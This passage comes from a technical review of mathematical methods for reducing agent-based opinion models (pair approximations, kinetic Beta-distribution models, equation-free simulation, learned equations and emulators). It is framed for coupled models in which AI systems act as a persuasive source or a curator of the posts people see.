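### Few contacts and rules that need several contacts to agree

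When μ is 2 or less, the formula predicts a plateau of zero and rapid consensus, and as μ falls towards 2, the predicted time to consensus approaches infinity. Simulations on random networks show neither effect. Pugliese and Castellano (2009), in *Heterogeneous pair approximation for voter models on networks*, traced the error to the assumption that all links are equally likely to be active. An agent with two contacts that has just copied one of them agrees with at least half of its contacts, while an agent with 50 contacts is only guaranteed to agree with the one it copied. Giving each combination of contact numbers its own density of active links removed the false transition and produced consensus times that closely matched simulations. For a public in which people have many contacts, the simpler version with a single density is good enough under linear copying.

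The correction matters more when people respond to several contacts at once, because active links then affect the trend of x. Jędrzejewski (2017), in *Pair approximation for the q-voter model with independence on complex networks*, studied agents who, with probability p, ignore others and pick an opinion at random. Otherwise, they consult q different contacts and adopt their opinion if they all agree. For q = 2, this is close to the rule with α = 2, under which a population can get stuck with either majority. This can happen only when p is below a critical value. On a network where agents have ten contacts on average, that value is 0.2855 in simulations, 0.2832 in the pair approximation and 0.333 in the mean-field approximation.

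At p = 0.3, the mean-field equation therefore has two stable states, each with a 69% majority on one side, while the simulated population returns to an even split. A modeller who ignored the network would give the coupled model a cultural lock-in that the agents do not produce. The same happens with other nonlinear rules. Peralta and colleagues found that an even split and two opposed majorities can all be stable only if α exceeds a threshold, which is 5 when everyone meets everyone and 6.14 when each agent has 15 contacts.

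Jędrzejewski's predictions are less accurate when the mean number of contacts is close to q. An agent then consults nearly all its contacts at once, and correlations among them, which the closure neglects, probably affect whether they are unanimous.

In *Nonlinear Voter Models*, Schweitzer and Behera gave each agent four neighbours on a grid and varied how strongly it responded when one or two of them disagreed with it. Besides takeover by one opinion and random coexistence, the pair approximation predicts that both opinions can last for a long time in separate patches, which simulations confirmed.

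### Clustered networks

The pair approximation treats an agent's contacts as independent, but in real social networks two friends of the same person often know each other (clustering). Jędrzejewski tested the approximation on ring networks, in which everyone knows their nearest neighbours, after redirecting some of the links at random. Redirecting links reduces clustering but leaves the mean number of contacts the same, so the pair approximation predicts the same outcome for all these networks. The simulated outcomes differed from that prediction until about 60% of the links had been redirected. Vazquez and Eguíluz also note that the plateau on clustered "small-world" networks lies below the value their formula gives. Clustering is probably the most serious of these problems for a human public, because it does not go away when people have more contacts.

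### Networks that change with opinions

People also drop contacts who disagree with them. In the adaptive voter model, each event picks one active link, meaning a link between two agents with different opinions. With probability r, one of the two agents cuts the link and connects to someone who shares its opinion. Otherwise, one of them copies the other. If r is high enough, the network soon splits into two camps with no connections between them, and both opinions survive.

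*Moment-Closure Approximations for Discrete Adaptive Networks* (Demirel, Vazquez and colleagues, 2012) applies the main closures to this model. For an even split of opinions and a mean of four contacts, closing the equations at the level of pairs gives a critical r of 0.75. A more detailed closure in *Exploring the adaptive voter model dynamics with a mathematical triple jump* (2013), which follows agents together with their neighbourhoods, gives 0.6. In simulations with 100,000 agents, reported in *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs* (Basak, Durrett and Zhang, 2015), the camps separate at about 0.42. For any r between 0.42 and 0.6, both closures predict lasting contact between camps that separate in the simulations.

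To find the source of the error, Demirel and colleagues took the numbers of three-agent chains from a simulation and put them into the equation for links, instead of estimating them with a closure. The equation then reproduced the simulated number of active links almost perfectly, so the error comes from the closure. They also found that more elaborate closures sometimes did worse than simple ones. Calculations designed for the threshold itself do better. The one in *Analytical calculation of fragmentation transitions in adaptive networks* (2010) agrees well with simulations, but it does not describe the rest of the dynamics.

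Basak and colleagues found that the pair approximation does not become exact as agents gain more contacts, as they had hoped it would, because the number of disagreeing contacts varies more from agent to agent than the closure allows. They simulated a version in which an agent who cuts a link picks a new contact from the whole population. With 2,500 agents and 50 contacts each, the number of active links stayed close to a fixed curve in x, an arch that reached zero at about 7% and 93%. At those points the minority loses all contact with the majority and keeps its opinion. One variable was therefore enough to describe this population until it split, but the curve had to come from simulation.

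### More detailed closures and what they cost

Approximate master equations drop the binomial assumption and instead track the share of agents with each combination of opinion, number of contacts and number of contacts who hold the position. Gleeson (2012), in *Binary-state dynamics on complex networks*, shows that the pair approximation follows from these equations if the number of contacts who hold the position is binomially distributed. He also shows that both methods give the same share of adopters at all times if agents never abandon the position after adopting it and their adoption rate is proportional to the number of adopters among their contacts. In other cases, the approximate master equations are more accurate, especially near a tipping point.

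The number of equations depends on $k_{max}$, the largest number of contacts any agent has. The last column gives the number of equations when $k_{max} = 50$.

| Closure | What it tracks | Equations | $k_{max}$ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | x | 1 | 1 |
| Pair approximation | x and ρ | 2 | 2 |
| Heterogeneous mean-field | x for each number of contacts | $k_{max}+1$ | 51 |
| Pair approximation by number of contacts | opinions and links for each number of contacts | $3k_{max}+1$ | 151 |
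| Heterogeneous pair approximation | links for each combination of contact numbers | about $k_{max}^2/2$ | about 1,300 |
| Approximate master equations | each agent's opinion and neighbourhood | $(k_{max}+1)(k_{max}+2)$ | 2,652 |

Only the first two fit into a coupled model with a handful of variables. The larger systems can still be used to check the small ones, since they run much faster than a simulation of a million agents. However, they do not account for clustering, because Gleeson's equations assume that an agent's contacts are not connected to one another.

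All these systems describe an infinite population. In *Stochastic pair approximation treatment of the noisy voter model*, Peralta, Carro and colleagues (2018) added chance to the pair approximation for the noisy voter model, which is the running model without its source. They kept the numbers of agents and active links as random quantities and tried two ways of closing the equations for their fluctuations. Expanding around the solution for an infinite population failed when spontaneous switching was rare, because the predicted fluctuations grew without limit. Expanding around the curve on which ρ follows x gave accurate results at every switching rate. They also showed that a network does more to a finite population than change its effective size, so replacing N by $N\mu^2/\mu_2$ is only a rough correction.

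### Agents with fixed preferences

*Partisan voter model on complex networks* (Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral, 2026) applies the pair approximation to a population in which each agent permanently prefers one of two opinions, with half preferring each. An agent who meets a contact with the other opinion adopts that opinion with probability (1 + ε)/2 if the agent prefers it, and with probability (1 − ε)/2 otherwise. The model needs six variables: two for the opinions and four for active links, which are distinguished by whether the agent at each end holds its preferred opinion.

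However strong the preferences are, the population on a random network settles at an even split, and the total density of active links is (μ − 2)/[2(μ − 1)], exactly as in the plain voter model. But preferences change which links are active. With eight contacts and ε = 0.5, 56% of active links join two agents who both hold their preferred opinion, compared with 25% when ε = 0. Most disagreements are then between people who are unlikely to give way, which can't be seen from x or ρ. Llabrés and colleagues also tried a version with a single density of active links, which reached the same equilibrium but predicted the path there inaccurately when preferences were strong.

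They then let agents connect mainly to others with the same preference or mainly to those with the opposite one. The pair approximation does not capture these connection patterns, so they simulated networks of 10,000 agents. The population stayed evenly split in every case, but ρ ranged from almost zero when like-minded agents were connected to very high when strong partisans were mostly connected to their opponents.

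### When to carry active links in a macro model

If people copy one contact at a time and all have similar numbers of contacts, the average trend of x does not depend on ρ, so a second variable adds nothing. If numbers of contacts are unequal, replacing x with ω in the evolution equation is more worthwhile than adding a second variable. The political equations may still need x, since each person has one vote, but x catches up with ω within a few months at c = 1.

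If people respond to several contacts at once, ρ does affect the trend. On a fixed network with little clustering, ρ adjusts quickly, so a modeller can correct the tipping points without adding a variable by inserting ρ's plateau value into the equation for x. The modeller has to derive that value from the rule people follow in the model, as Jędrzejewski did for the q-voter model, because the formula above applies only to linear copying.

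A separate variable is worthwhile when ρ can change while x stays the same. Suppose AI systems increasingly choose whose posts people read, and that they favour like-minded authors. As AI's economic share K grows, people meet less disagreement, even if nobody has changed their mind yet. If support for regulation or trust in elections depends on how often people hear the other side, x alone would not capture the effect.

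The pair approximation is a poor equation for that variable, however. In the sorted country, 60 districts are for the source's position and 40 are against. If 1% of all connections are active, each person has eight contacts and c = 1 per month, the pair approximation moves ρ halfway to its plateau of 0.41 in about two and a half months, because it assumes that contacts come from all over the country. If people mix freely within districts, the agents take about a year and a half, because opinions have to cross the few connections between the two groups of districts. With 0.1% of connections active, the agents take about 15 years, while the pair approximation gives four months. A sorted society needs either an equation for each community or an equation for ρ fitted to simulations.

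Simulations can also show whether the coupled model needs a separate equation for ρ. The modeller runs the agent-based model from several starting points, under the range of conditions that the economic and political equations could produce, and plots ρ against x. If all runs soon fall on one curve, as they did for Basak and colleagues, ρ can be read from the curve given x. If runs with the same x keep different values of ρ for as long as the economy takes to change, the coupled model should include both as state variables.

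## Equations for the whole distribution of opinions

On many questions, people hold positions between full support and full rejection. For example, someone may want AI systems to advise judges but not replace them. Models with continuous opinions place each person at a point w between −1 and 1. A curve f(w) then describes the population, and the area under it over any range is the share of people in that range. A coupled model cannot track a whole curve, but under some rules for how people influence one another, the mean opinion and one other number determine the curve completely.

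### Compromise and private noise

Most of this work builds on a model that Toscani, in *Kinetic models of opinion formation*, proposed in 2006. When a person with opinion w talks to someone with opinion $w_*$, the first person's new opinion is

$$w' = w - \gamma P(|w|)(w - w_*) + \eta\, D(|w|).$$

The second term represents compromise. The constant γ, which lies between 0 and 1/2, sets how far people move towards each other. The third term is private noise, which represents what people read or think about on their own. In it, η is a random number with mean zero and variance σ². The functions P and D let both effects weaken near the extremes. If P = 1 and γ = 0.1, a person at −0.4 and one at 0.6 move to −0.3 and 0.5 before noise, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

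Toscani treats conversations like collisions between gas molecules, and the resulting equation for f resembles the one Boltzmann found for gases. At each opinion it adds the people whom conversations bring there and subtracts those who leave. For any function φ(w), the population average of φ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \varphi(w) f(w)\,dw = \iint \big\langle \varphi(w') - \varphi(w)\big\rangle f(w) f(w_*)\,dw\,dw_*,$$

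where the angle brackets average over the noise and each person has one conversation per unit of time. The product $f(w)f(w_*)$ is the mean-field assumption again, since it means that people meet at random.

Choosing φ = w gives the equation for the mean opinion m. With P = 1 the mean stays constant, because one person moves up by as much as the other moves down. (If everyone is at −1 or 1, this m is the same as the earlier m = 2x − 1.)

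### The limit of many small changes

The Boltzmann-type equation is hard to solve, so Toscani considers conversations that are frequent but change little. For a small change, φ(w′) − φ(w) is approximately a first-order term, proportional to w′ − w, plus a second-order term, proportional to its square. On average, the first-order term contains only compromise, which is of size γ. The second-order term contains the noise, of size σ², and the square of the compromise, of size γ². If γ and σ² both shrink while their ratio λ = σ²/γ stays fixed, the γ² part becomes negligible and the other two remain in balance. With time measured as τ = γt, the result is a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a distribution drifts and spreads:

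$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tau} = \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big[(w-m) f\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w^2}\big[D^2 f\big].$$

The first term on the right pulls opinions towards the mean, and the second spreads them out. The noise-to-compromise ratio λ is the only parameter left. Toscani calls the limit that gives this equation the quasi-invariant opinion limit.

### From one peak to two

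To solve for the steady state, we need to choose D. Toscani's most convenient choice is $D = \sqrt{1-w^2}$, which makes noise strongest for neutral people and zero at the extremes. Drift and spreading then cancel when

$$f(w) = C\,(1+w)^{\frac{1+m}{\lambda}-1}\,(1-w)^{\frac{1-m}{\lambda}-1},$$

where C makes the total area 1. This is a Beta distribution stretched over [−1, 1]. It has mean m and variance

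$$V = (1-m^2)\,\frac{\lambda}{2+\lambda}.$$

(The Beta distribution also describes how the share x in a finite population fluctuates over time, which is a separate use of the same formula.)

For m = 0, increasing λ turns one peak in the middle into two at the ends:

| λ | Shape | Variance | Share between −0.5 and 0.5 | Share beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | one peak at 0 | 0.11 | 86% | 0.04% |
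| 1 | flat | 0.33 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | peaks at −1 and 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 29% |

The two camps form because noise moves people's opinions around the scale but weakens near the ends, so opinions that get there tend to stay. Nobody in this model prefers an extreme, and the noise doesn't favor either direction.

*Kinetic models for epidemic dynamics in the presence of opinion polarization* (Zanella, 2022) checked the limit by simulating a million agents with λ = 0.25 and λ = 2. The simulated distributions approached the Beta curves as each change in opinion got smaller. The paper calls a population polarized if λ > 1, but this threshold is exact only for m = 0. In general, the distribution has a single peak inside the scale if λ < 1 − |m| and a peak at each end if λ > 1 + |m|. Between these values, the only peak is at the end nearer the mean.

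The threshold also depends on D. Toscani also solved the equation for D = 1 − w², which makes the noise fade faster near the extremes. For m = 0, the middle peak then splits at λ = 0.5 instead of 1, and the two peaks lie inside the scale, at ±0.87 when λ = 2. A population with λ = 0.75 therefore has two peaks with this D but only one with the earlier D. Toscani gives no data for choosing between them, so a modeller predicting whether a society splits into camps would have to measure how often people with strong views change their minds on their own.

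### When two numbers are enough

Inserting φ = w² into the Fokker–Planck equation with $D = \sqrt{1-w^2}$ gives

$$\frac{dV}{d\tau} = -2V + \lambda(1-m^2-V).$$

The right side of the variance equation contains only V, m and the constant λ, so the equation is exact at all times, including before the population reaches its steady state. Each equation for a higher moment (the average of w³, w⁴ and so on) likewise contains only that moment and lower ones. A coupled model could use m and V as its two cultural state variables and, once opinions have settled, reconstruct the whole distribution of opinions from them.

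The second number is useful even for an output as simple as a vote. Suppose m = 0.2 and everyone with an opinion above zero votes in favour. If everyone is at an extreme, 60% vote in favour. If opinions follow the Beta curve with λ = 0.2, about 75% do, and if everyone holds the mean opinion, the vote is unanimous. The conversion x = (1 + m)/2, which is exact when only two opinions are possible, gives the right answer only in the first case.

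After small changes to the model, the moment equations no longer form a closed set. With D = 1 − w², the noise term contains w⁴, so the variance equation contains the fourth moment. Each further equation depends on a still higher moment, and the chain never ends, as with agents who consult two contacts. Moment closure ends the chain by assuming a shape for the distribution. A modeller picks a family of distributions with as many parameters as tracked moments, finds the member that matches those moments, and calculates the missing moment from it. The Beta family is a natural choice for opinions because it can represent consensus, an even spread and two camps.

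### Where the assumed shape is wrong

Suppose people with strong views compromise less, so that P = 1 − w². The mean is then no longer constant. Without noise, Toscani's equation for it is

$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = \langle w^3\rangle - m\langle w^2\rangle.$$

In a population where 10% of people are at 0.9 and the other 90% are at −0.1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.09, but the third moment is 0.072, so the mean moves towards the committed minority. If the minority is instead at −0.9 and the majority at 0.1, the mean and variance are the same, but the mean moves the other way. No equation in m and V alone can give the right direction in both cases. A Beta closure would predict no movement, because a Beta distribution with mean 0 is symmetric.

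Bounded confidence causes a different problem because the speed at which the variance shrinks depends on how many pairs are close enough to compromise (within a distance Δ), which no finite list of moments determines. In Zanella's simulation with Δ = 0.5 and weak noise, an initially even spread of opinions separated into clusters around −0.5 and 0.5. Two equal clusters at these points have mean 0 and variance 0.25. The Beta curve with the same mean and variance has a single peak at 0 and places 31% of people between −0.25 and 0.25, where the clustered population has hardly anyone. Zanella had to solve the equation for the full distribution in this case.

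The small-change assumption can fail too. For example, people might ignore one another and hear messages from two equally likely channels, one arguing for −1 and the other for 1. Each message moves a listener two thirds of the way to the channel's position. After any message, a listener is either above 1/3 or below −1/3, so the middle third of the scale is empty. A second message empties the middle third of each remaining part, and so on without end. The steady state is a fractal called the Cantor distribution. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.5, the same as for the Beta distribution with λ = 2, which has 22% of people in the middle third. The moment equations still close, because each message changes an opinion by a linear rule, but the first few moments give little information about where opinions lie on the scale.

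Real opinions are too noisy for anyone to observe an exact fractal. The example still matters for AI systems that change people's opinions in large steps, because an equation that assumes small steps could wrongly predict a moderate public.

### Ways of adding a dominant source

The running model is easy to translate to continuous opinions. Let people compromise at rate κ, drift towards neutrality at rate 2a, and drift towards a source at w = 1 at rate s. The mean then follows

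$$\frac{dm}{dt} = s(1-m) - 2am,$$

which is the running model's equation written in terms of m. Compromise cancels, as copying did before, and m settles at 0.5 for a = 0.05 and s = 0.1 per month.

The spread does depend on compromise. If the noise has variance σ² per month, the steady state is a Beta distribution with λ = σ²/(κ + 2a + s). For κ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.4, λ is 2 without a source, and the population splits into two equal camps. Adding the source lowers λ to 1.33 and the variance from 0.5 to 0.3. Only the camp at the source's end remains, and about 80% of people are on the source's side of neutral, compared with 75% in the two-opinion version.

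This source narrows the range of opinion because it moves distant people more than those who already agree. *Recent advances in opinion modeling* (Albi, Pareschi and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy maker or media outlet that instead gives everyone the same push, chosen to bring opinions close to a target without too much effort. If compromise is symmetric, this uniform push controls only the mean. It leaves the distances between people unchanged, so it cannot guarantee consensus. The two descriptions can therefore predict the same shift in the mean but differ on whether polarization falls. A pull towards a position seems the better description of an AI system that always argues for one view, since people who already hold that view have no reason to move further.

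A source may also fail to reach some people because of what they think. Düring, Fraia and Licciardi (2026), in *From graphons to real-world networks*, base their model on Hallin's theory of political journalism, which distinguishes views that everyone shares, views open to legitimate debate and views that journalists treat as beyond the pale. Media in the model influence only people whose opinions lie in a chosen set S, such as the range of legitimate debate. When people in S can move freely towards the target opinion $w_d$, the media's contribution to dm/dt is proportional to

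$$M_S\,(w_d - \bar w_S),$$

where $M_S$ is the share of people in S and $\bar w_S$ is their mean opinion. Suppose the media reach everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 and argue for 0.5. In the two populations from the table with λ = 0.25 and λ = 2, the mean is 0 in both, but the source reaches 86% of people in the first and 33% in the second. It therefore moves the mean 2.6 times as fast at the start in the first population. The effect of the source now depends on polarization, so the equation for the mean no longer closes on its own.

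Düring and colleagues also place people on a network, using a graphon, a function that gives the strength of interaction between any two positions. The steady state at each position is then a Beta curve with different parameters inside and outside S, joined at the boundaries, so a single mean is again not enough to describe a population divided into communities. Personal AI systems may be less selective than Hallin's journalists, because they can discuss views that newspapers refuse to print.

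### What happens when another system is attached

Epidemiologists have coupled equations of this kind to models of how a disease spreads. In their models, w is a person's willingness to take precautions, and in the simplest case the chance of infection between two people is proportional to (1 − w)(1 − $w_*$). Precautions affect the epidemic, much as public opinion about AI might affect the economy. In some of the models, the epidemic also affects people's willingness to take precautions.

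Zanella's model divides people into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered, and people compromise only with others in the same group. The number of new infections depends on the mean opinions of the susceptible and infectious groups, and the equations for those means contain second moments. Zanella assumes that opinions settle much faster than the disease spreads and takes the missing moments from the Beta distribution. For the susceptible group this gives

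$$\frac{dm_S}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{4}\,(1-m_I)\,I\,V_S,$$

where β is the transmission rate, I is the infectious share of the population, $m_S$ and $m_I$ are the mean opinions of the susceptible and infectious groups, and $V_S$ is the variance among the susceptible. The mean rises because careless people catch the disease first and leave the group. Nobody has to become more cautious for this to happen.

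Zanella found that polarization increased total infections in a cautious population (initial mean opinion 0.5) but reduced them in a careless one (initial mean −0.5). The equations suggest why. Newly infected people have a mean opinion of $m_S - V_S/(1-m_S)$, so they are more careless than the group they came from. With λ = 2, their average carelessness, 1 − w, is 1.25 instead of 0.5 in the cautious population, but 1.75 instead of 1.5 in the careless one. Polarization therefore makes the people who spread the disease much more infectious in the cautious population but only slightly more so in the careless one, where it mainly creates a group who protect themselves fully.

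The closed equations matched the full distribution model when opinions settled quickly. But Zanella ran that comparison with λ = 0.001, a value at which nearly everyone ends up agreeing, so it is weak evidence that the closure works for a polarized public.

In *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* (Bondesan, Vecchio and colleagues, 2026), people also talk to those in other groups, often enough that all groups share one mean opinion. New infections then occur at a rate proportional to (1 − m)², and λ disappears from the equations. Both this model and Zanella's use Toscani's rule with the same noise, but polarization affects the size of the epidemic only in Zanella's, because the models differ in who talks to whom.

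It also matters that the chance of infection is linear in each person's opinion. If precautions had a quadratic effect, with the chance proportional to (1 − w)²(1 − $w_*$)², the rate would contain $[(1-m)^2+V]^2$. At m = 0, a population with λ = 2 would then have 2.25 times the transmission of one in full agreement. Economic and political equations likewise need only the mean if they are linear in individual opinions, and otherwise need at least the variance as well.

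Bondesan and colleagues also include a source, a background opinion formed by news and public health messages. It moves from −1 towards 1 as the infected share I grows, following $1-2(1-I)^r$. They fitted the model to the first wave of COVID-19 in Italy and obtained r ≈ 423, so the background opinion reached neutral when only 0.16% of the population was infected. The fit is close (R² of about 0.97), but they inferred the opinion from the infection numbers instead of measuring it. The fit also covers the weeks after the national lockdown began, and they acknowledge that the model cannot separate voluntary caution from the effect of the lockdown. A culture variable fitted to economic data would have the same weakness, since it would absorb every influence that the rest of the model left out.

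*Kinetic SIS opinion-driven models with asymmetric awareness feedback* (Pinasco, Saintier and colleagues, 2026) describes an epidemic that changes people's opinions through personal experience. People who catch the disease become more cautious, and those who meet an infectious person without catching it become more careless. When each such encounter had a small effect on opinion, the disease died out in the simulation. When the effect was five times as large, the initially cautious population became overconfident and an outbreak followed. A public that has relied on AI systems many times without noticing any harm could become careless in a similar way, although nobody has fitted such a model to data on AI use.

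Pinasco and colleagues reduce the model to two equations, one for the infected share and one for the mean opinion, and prove a bound on the error. If ε is the typical time between conversations, the difference from the full model is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \varepsilon e^{Ct}$, where C is another constant. The bound grows exponentially with time, so it guarantees little for a model meant to cover decades, though the actual error may be much smaller. The proof also assumes no private noise, and without noise everyone quickly comes to hold the same opinion. For populations with noise, they derive the two equations by a plausible argument and support them with simulations of a million agents in which noise was weak compared with compromise.

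## Numerical reductions and the memory they need

For many agent-based models, nobody can derive an equation for the aggregates. The agents may differ in too many ways, or the available closures may be too inaccurate, as they are for a sorted society. A modeller can still simulate the agents and either use the simulations in place of the equation or fit an equation to them. Both approaches work best when the current values of the aggregates are enough to determine their later values, and the current value of a single opinion share often isn't enough.

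### Simulating in short bursts

Equation-free methods estimate how fast the aggregates are changing from a short simulation, each time the modeller needs to know. Researchers used them on chemical reactions and liquid crystals before they applied them to epidemics and social networks. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Choose values for the aggregates, such as x = 0.3.
2. Build a population of agents that has these values.
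3. Simulate the agents for a short time, usually in many separate runs.
4. Measure the aggregates during this burst and average them over the runs.
5. Estimate the aggregates' rates of change from the last few measurements.
6. Extrapolate the aggregates over a further period without simulating anything, then return to step 2 with the new values.

In the running model with c = 1, a = 0.05 and s = 0.1 per month, a population that starts at x = 0.3 reaches 0.343 on average after half a month. Extrapolating at the same rate for another half month gives 0.386, close to the exact value of 0.382. But with only 1,000 agents, chance typically moves x by about 0.016 in half a month, more than a third of the average change. Averaging over 100 runs reduces this error to 0.0016, while with a million agents one run is enough.

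*Equation-Free Multiscale Computations in Social Networks* (Tsoumanis, Siettos and colleagues, 2009) applies the approach to 20,000 agents whose emotional states lie between −1 and 1. An agent's state fades towards zero, rises with good news, falls with bad news, and shifts when the agent compares itself with a random contact. Agents with more contacts make more comparisons. In simulations, an agent's state soon came to depend mainly on its number of contacts. Tsoumanis and colleagues therefore sorted the agents by number of contacts, divided them into 80 equal groups and used each group's average state as an aggregate.

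*Modeling Heterogeneity in Networks using Uncertainty Quantification Tools* (Rajendran, Tsoumanis and colleagues, 2015) replaced these 80 averages with the ten coefficients of a smooth curve relating the average state to the number of contacts. The method alternated ten simulated steps with ten extrapolated ones. It closely followed a full simulation with half as many simulated steps, a modest speed-up for such an elaborate method. Larger speed-ups require aggregates that change much more slowly than everything else, so that each extrapolation can span many times more steps than the simulation before it.

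### Finding steady states and tipping points

The modeller can use the same bursts to find steady states without waiting for the population to reach them. Let Φ(x) be the average share at the end of a burst that starts at x, so that Φ(x) = x in a steady state. In the running model, half-month bursts from 0.30 and 0.40 raise the share by 0.0428 and 0.0333. A straight line through these two increases reaches zero at x = 0.75, which is the equilibrium. The population would take over a year to get close to it. When the increase does not vary linearly with x, the modeller starts new bursts from the estimate and repeats the calculation, which is Newton's method.

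The slope of Φ shows whether a steady state is stable. In this example, two populations that start 0.10 apart end the burst 0.0905 apart, so the slope is 0.905 and deviations shrink. Deviations grow when the slope is above 1, and the slope is exactly 1 at a tipping point where a stable and an unstable state merge. An ordinary simulation never settles in an unstable state, but a modeller needs to locate it because its position determines how large a shock must be to move the population from one stable state to another.

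Tsoumanis and colleagues traced the steady states of their model as the network became denser. The population had one stable state with about 11 contacts per agent, three with about 13, and two above about 31. Ordinary simulations showed only that one tipping point lay between 11.9 and 12.7 contacts. The equation-free calculation, which averaged 1,920 runs each time it evaluated Φ, placed it at about 12.4 and also found the unstable states.

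### Rebuilding the agents consistently

Step 2 of the procedure is the hardest to get right, because very different populations can have the same aggregates. If a modeller sets x = 0.6 and gives each agent the source's position with probability 0.6, the result is always a mixed country rather than a sorted one. Choosing how to build the agents is therefore a closure, even without an explicit equation.

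Simulation can correct some of these errors. In the running model with eight contacts per agent, the share of active links returns to its usual value within a month or two, so the modeller can ignore the start of each burst. But a burst of that length is too short to turn a mixed country into a sorted one, so if the sorting matters, the aggregates have to include it.

Rajendran and colleagues point out that the network raises the same issue. Putting the rebuilt agents back on the original network gives the future of one society, while drawing a new network each time, with the same distribution of contacts, gives the average over many societies of that kind. A model of a real country needs the original network, or at least one with the same communities.

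Agents whose opinions lie on a scale can conveniently be rebuilt from a few numbers. Cisternas, Gear and colleagues (2018), in *Equation-free modeling of evolving diseases*, simulated a virus whose strains lie along a line. They sorted the infected people by strain and recorded the strain at ten evenly spaced positions in that order. Doing the same for recovered people and adding three totals gave 23 aggregates. Recording opinions this way would preserve two separate clusters, which a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance does not.

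*Noise Reduction in Coarse Bifurcation Analysis of Stochastic Agent-Based Models* (Avitabile, Hoyle and Samaey, 2014) studies consumers who repeatedly choose between two products, weighing their own view of quality against what others buy. With 40,000 agents, purchases were evenly split when the average weight on others' choices was 0.05. When it was 0.5, nearly all agents bought the same product within ten rounds, although about half preferred the other one. If all agents draw their preferences from the same distribution, the average purchase is a good enough aggregate. With some further simplifications, a formula gives a tipping point at a weight of about 0.23.

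That formula no longer applies when the population has two factions with opposed preferences. For that case, Avitabile and colleagues used one aggregate per agent, the probability that the agent buys a given product. They found that a stable division between the factions breaks down when preferences are less sharply opposed. One product then takes over most of the population, leaving pockets of resistance.

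To calculate slopes, Avitabile and colleagues had to compare simulation bursts from two almost identical starting points. Dividing a noisy difference by a small distance magnifies the noise, so halving the distance requires four times as many runs for the same precision. Rebuilding the agents adds another error, because ten runs can represent a probability of 0.3 or 0.4 but not 0.337. To deal with both problems, they used the same random numbers for both bursts and gave the runs slightly different weights, so that the weighted averages matched the chosen values exactly.

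### Learning an equation from simulations

Equation-free methods produce no explicit equation for the aggregates, and every step of the coupled model requires new simulations of the agents. Fitting an equation to simulation results avoids both problems. *Data-driven model reduction of agent-based systems using the Koopman generator* (Niemann, Klus and Schütte, 2020) does this for a model with copying and spontaneous switching between three opinions. The Koopman generator is an operator that gives the expected rate of change of any function of the aggregates. Applying it to an aggregate x gives the average trend, and applying it to x² as well gives the size of the fluctuations.

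If everyone can meet everyone in the running model, the average change of x per month and the average squared change per month, both measured over very short times, are

$$a+s-(2a+s)\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\Big[a+s+(2c-s)\,x-2c\,x^2\Big].$$

The copying rate c appears only in the fluctuations, so a model that learns both quantities can recover it.

Niemann and colleagues estimated the two quantities from thousands of very short simulations with different starting shares and fitted polynomials to the results. For 5,000 agents who could all meet, the learned equation gave averages and standard deviations almost indistinguishable from the theoretical ones. For ten agents, more simulations did not help, because each change of mind moves the shares too much for an equation that assumes small steps.

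The method was less successful on a random network of 500 agents with about 50 contacts each. The learned equation followed the agents for a short time and then drifted away, though it did better than the equation for a population in which everyone can meet. Niemann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the sparse network. The short bursts probably contributed too. They lasted 0.01 time units, while agents copied each other at rates of 1 to 2 per unit, so connected agents had almost no time to become more alike than random pairs.

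Sparse regression is a related way to find equations. The modeller lists candidate terms, such as x, x² and xK, and fits them to the observed changes with a penalty that removes terms that contribute little to the fit. The best-known version is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). For systems without randomness, SINDy is equivalent to the Koopman approach.

Sparse regression also works on real data, if there is enough of it. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (Roman, Soloviy and Kubeczko, 2026) fitted ten coupled equations to European indicators from 2005 to 2025, including policy stringency, finance for the green transition, digitalisation and social wellbeing, and continued the equations to 2045. With ten variables, each equation has 66 possible terms up to second order, so many different sets of feedbacks are likely to fit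 twenty years of data about equally well. Roman and colleagues say their model is not a forecasting tool, and equations for gradual disempowerment fitted to national statistics would deserve the same caution. Simulations can supply far more data, but those data describe only the simulated society.

### Emulators and the limits of their training data

An emulator is a statistical model that predicts the results of a simulation from its settings. A modeller might run 200 simulations with different values of a, c and s, record the share of agents who hold the source's position at the end, and fit a function to the results. The function takes a fraction of a second to evaluate. Niemann and colleagues mention calibration and sensitivity analysis as uses for such models, since both require very many evaluations.

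Gaussian processes and neural networks are common emulators. A Gaussian process bases its prediction mainly on the training runs with the most similar settings, and its error range widens as the settings move away from them. Neural networks handle many inputs and very large numbers of runs better, but a standard one gives no error range. To represent culture in a coupled model, either type would normally have to predict the next value of x from the present x and K. An emulator that predicts the final share instead is useful only if opinions settle much faster than the economy changes.

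Emulators and fitted equations can fail badly outside the range of their training data. One example is the population in which agents switch only when two contacts disagree with them (α = 2), with c = 1, a = 0.05 and 5% initially holding the source's position. According to the mean-field equation, this share stays at about 5% without a source, but settles at 9% for a source of strength s = 0.03 and at 14% for s = 0.06. A smooth curve through these three values gives 23% for s = 0.1. But the lower stable state vanishes at s ≈ 0.093, so the share actually rises to 95%, a jump that nothing in the training data suggests.

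Models of disempowerment are especially exposed to this problem because they are meant to explore conditions that no society has experienced. If the source grows stronger with AI's economic share K, the coupled model will push s towards the edge of the training range by itself. The agent simulations should therefore cover every value of K that the coupled model can reach. If a run still leaves the training range, the modeller has to simulate the agents under the new conditions before trusting the result.

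### Why discarded variables return as memory

More simulations do not help if the present aggregates are not enough to predict the next ones. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which comes from statistical physics, shows what is missing. Suppose x is the aggregate we keep and y stands for everything we discard, such as who holds which opinion. The next value of x depends on the present x and y. The present y in turn depends on the previous x and y, so we can substitute these for it. Each further substitution replaces the hidden state with an older value of x and a still older hidden state. Going back to the start gives

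$$x_{t+1} = F_0(x_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{t} F_k(x_{t-k}) + \xi_{t+1}.$$

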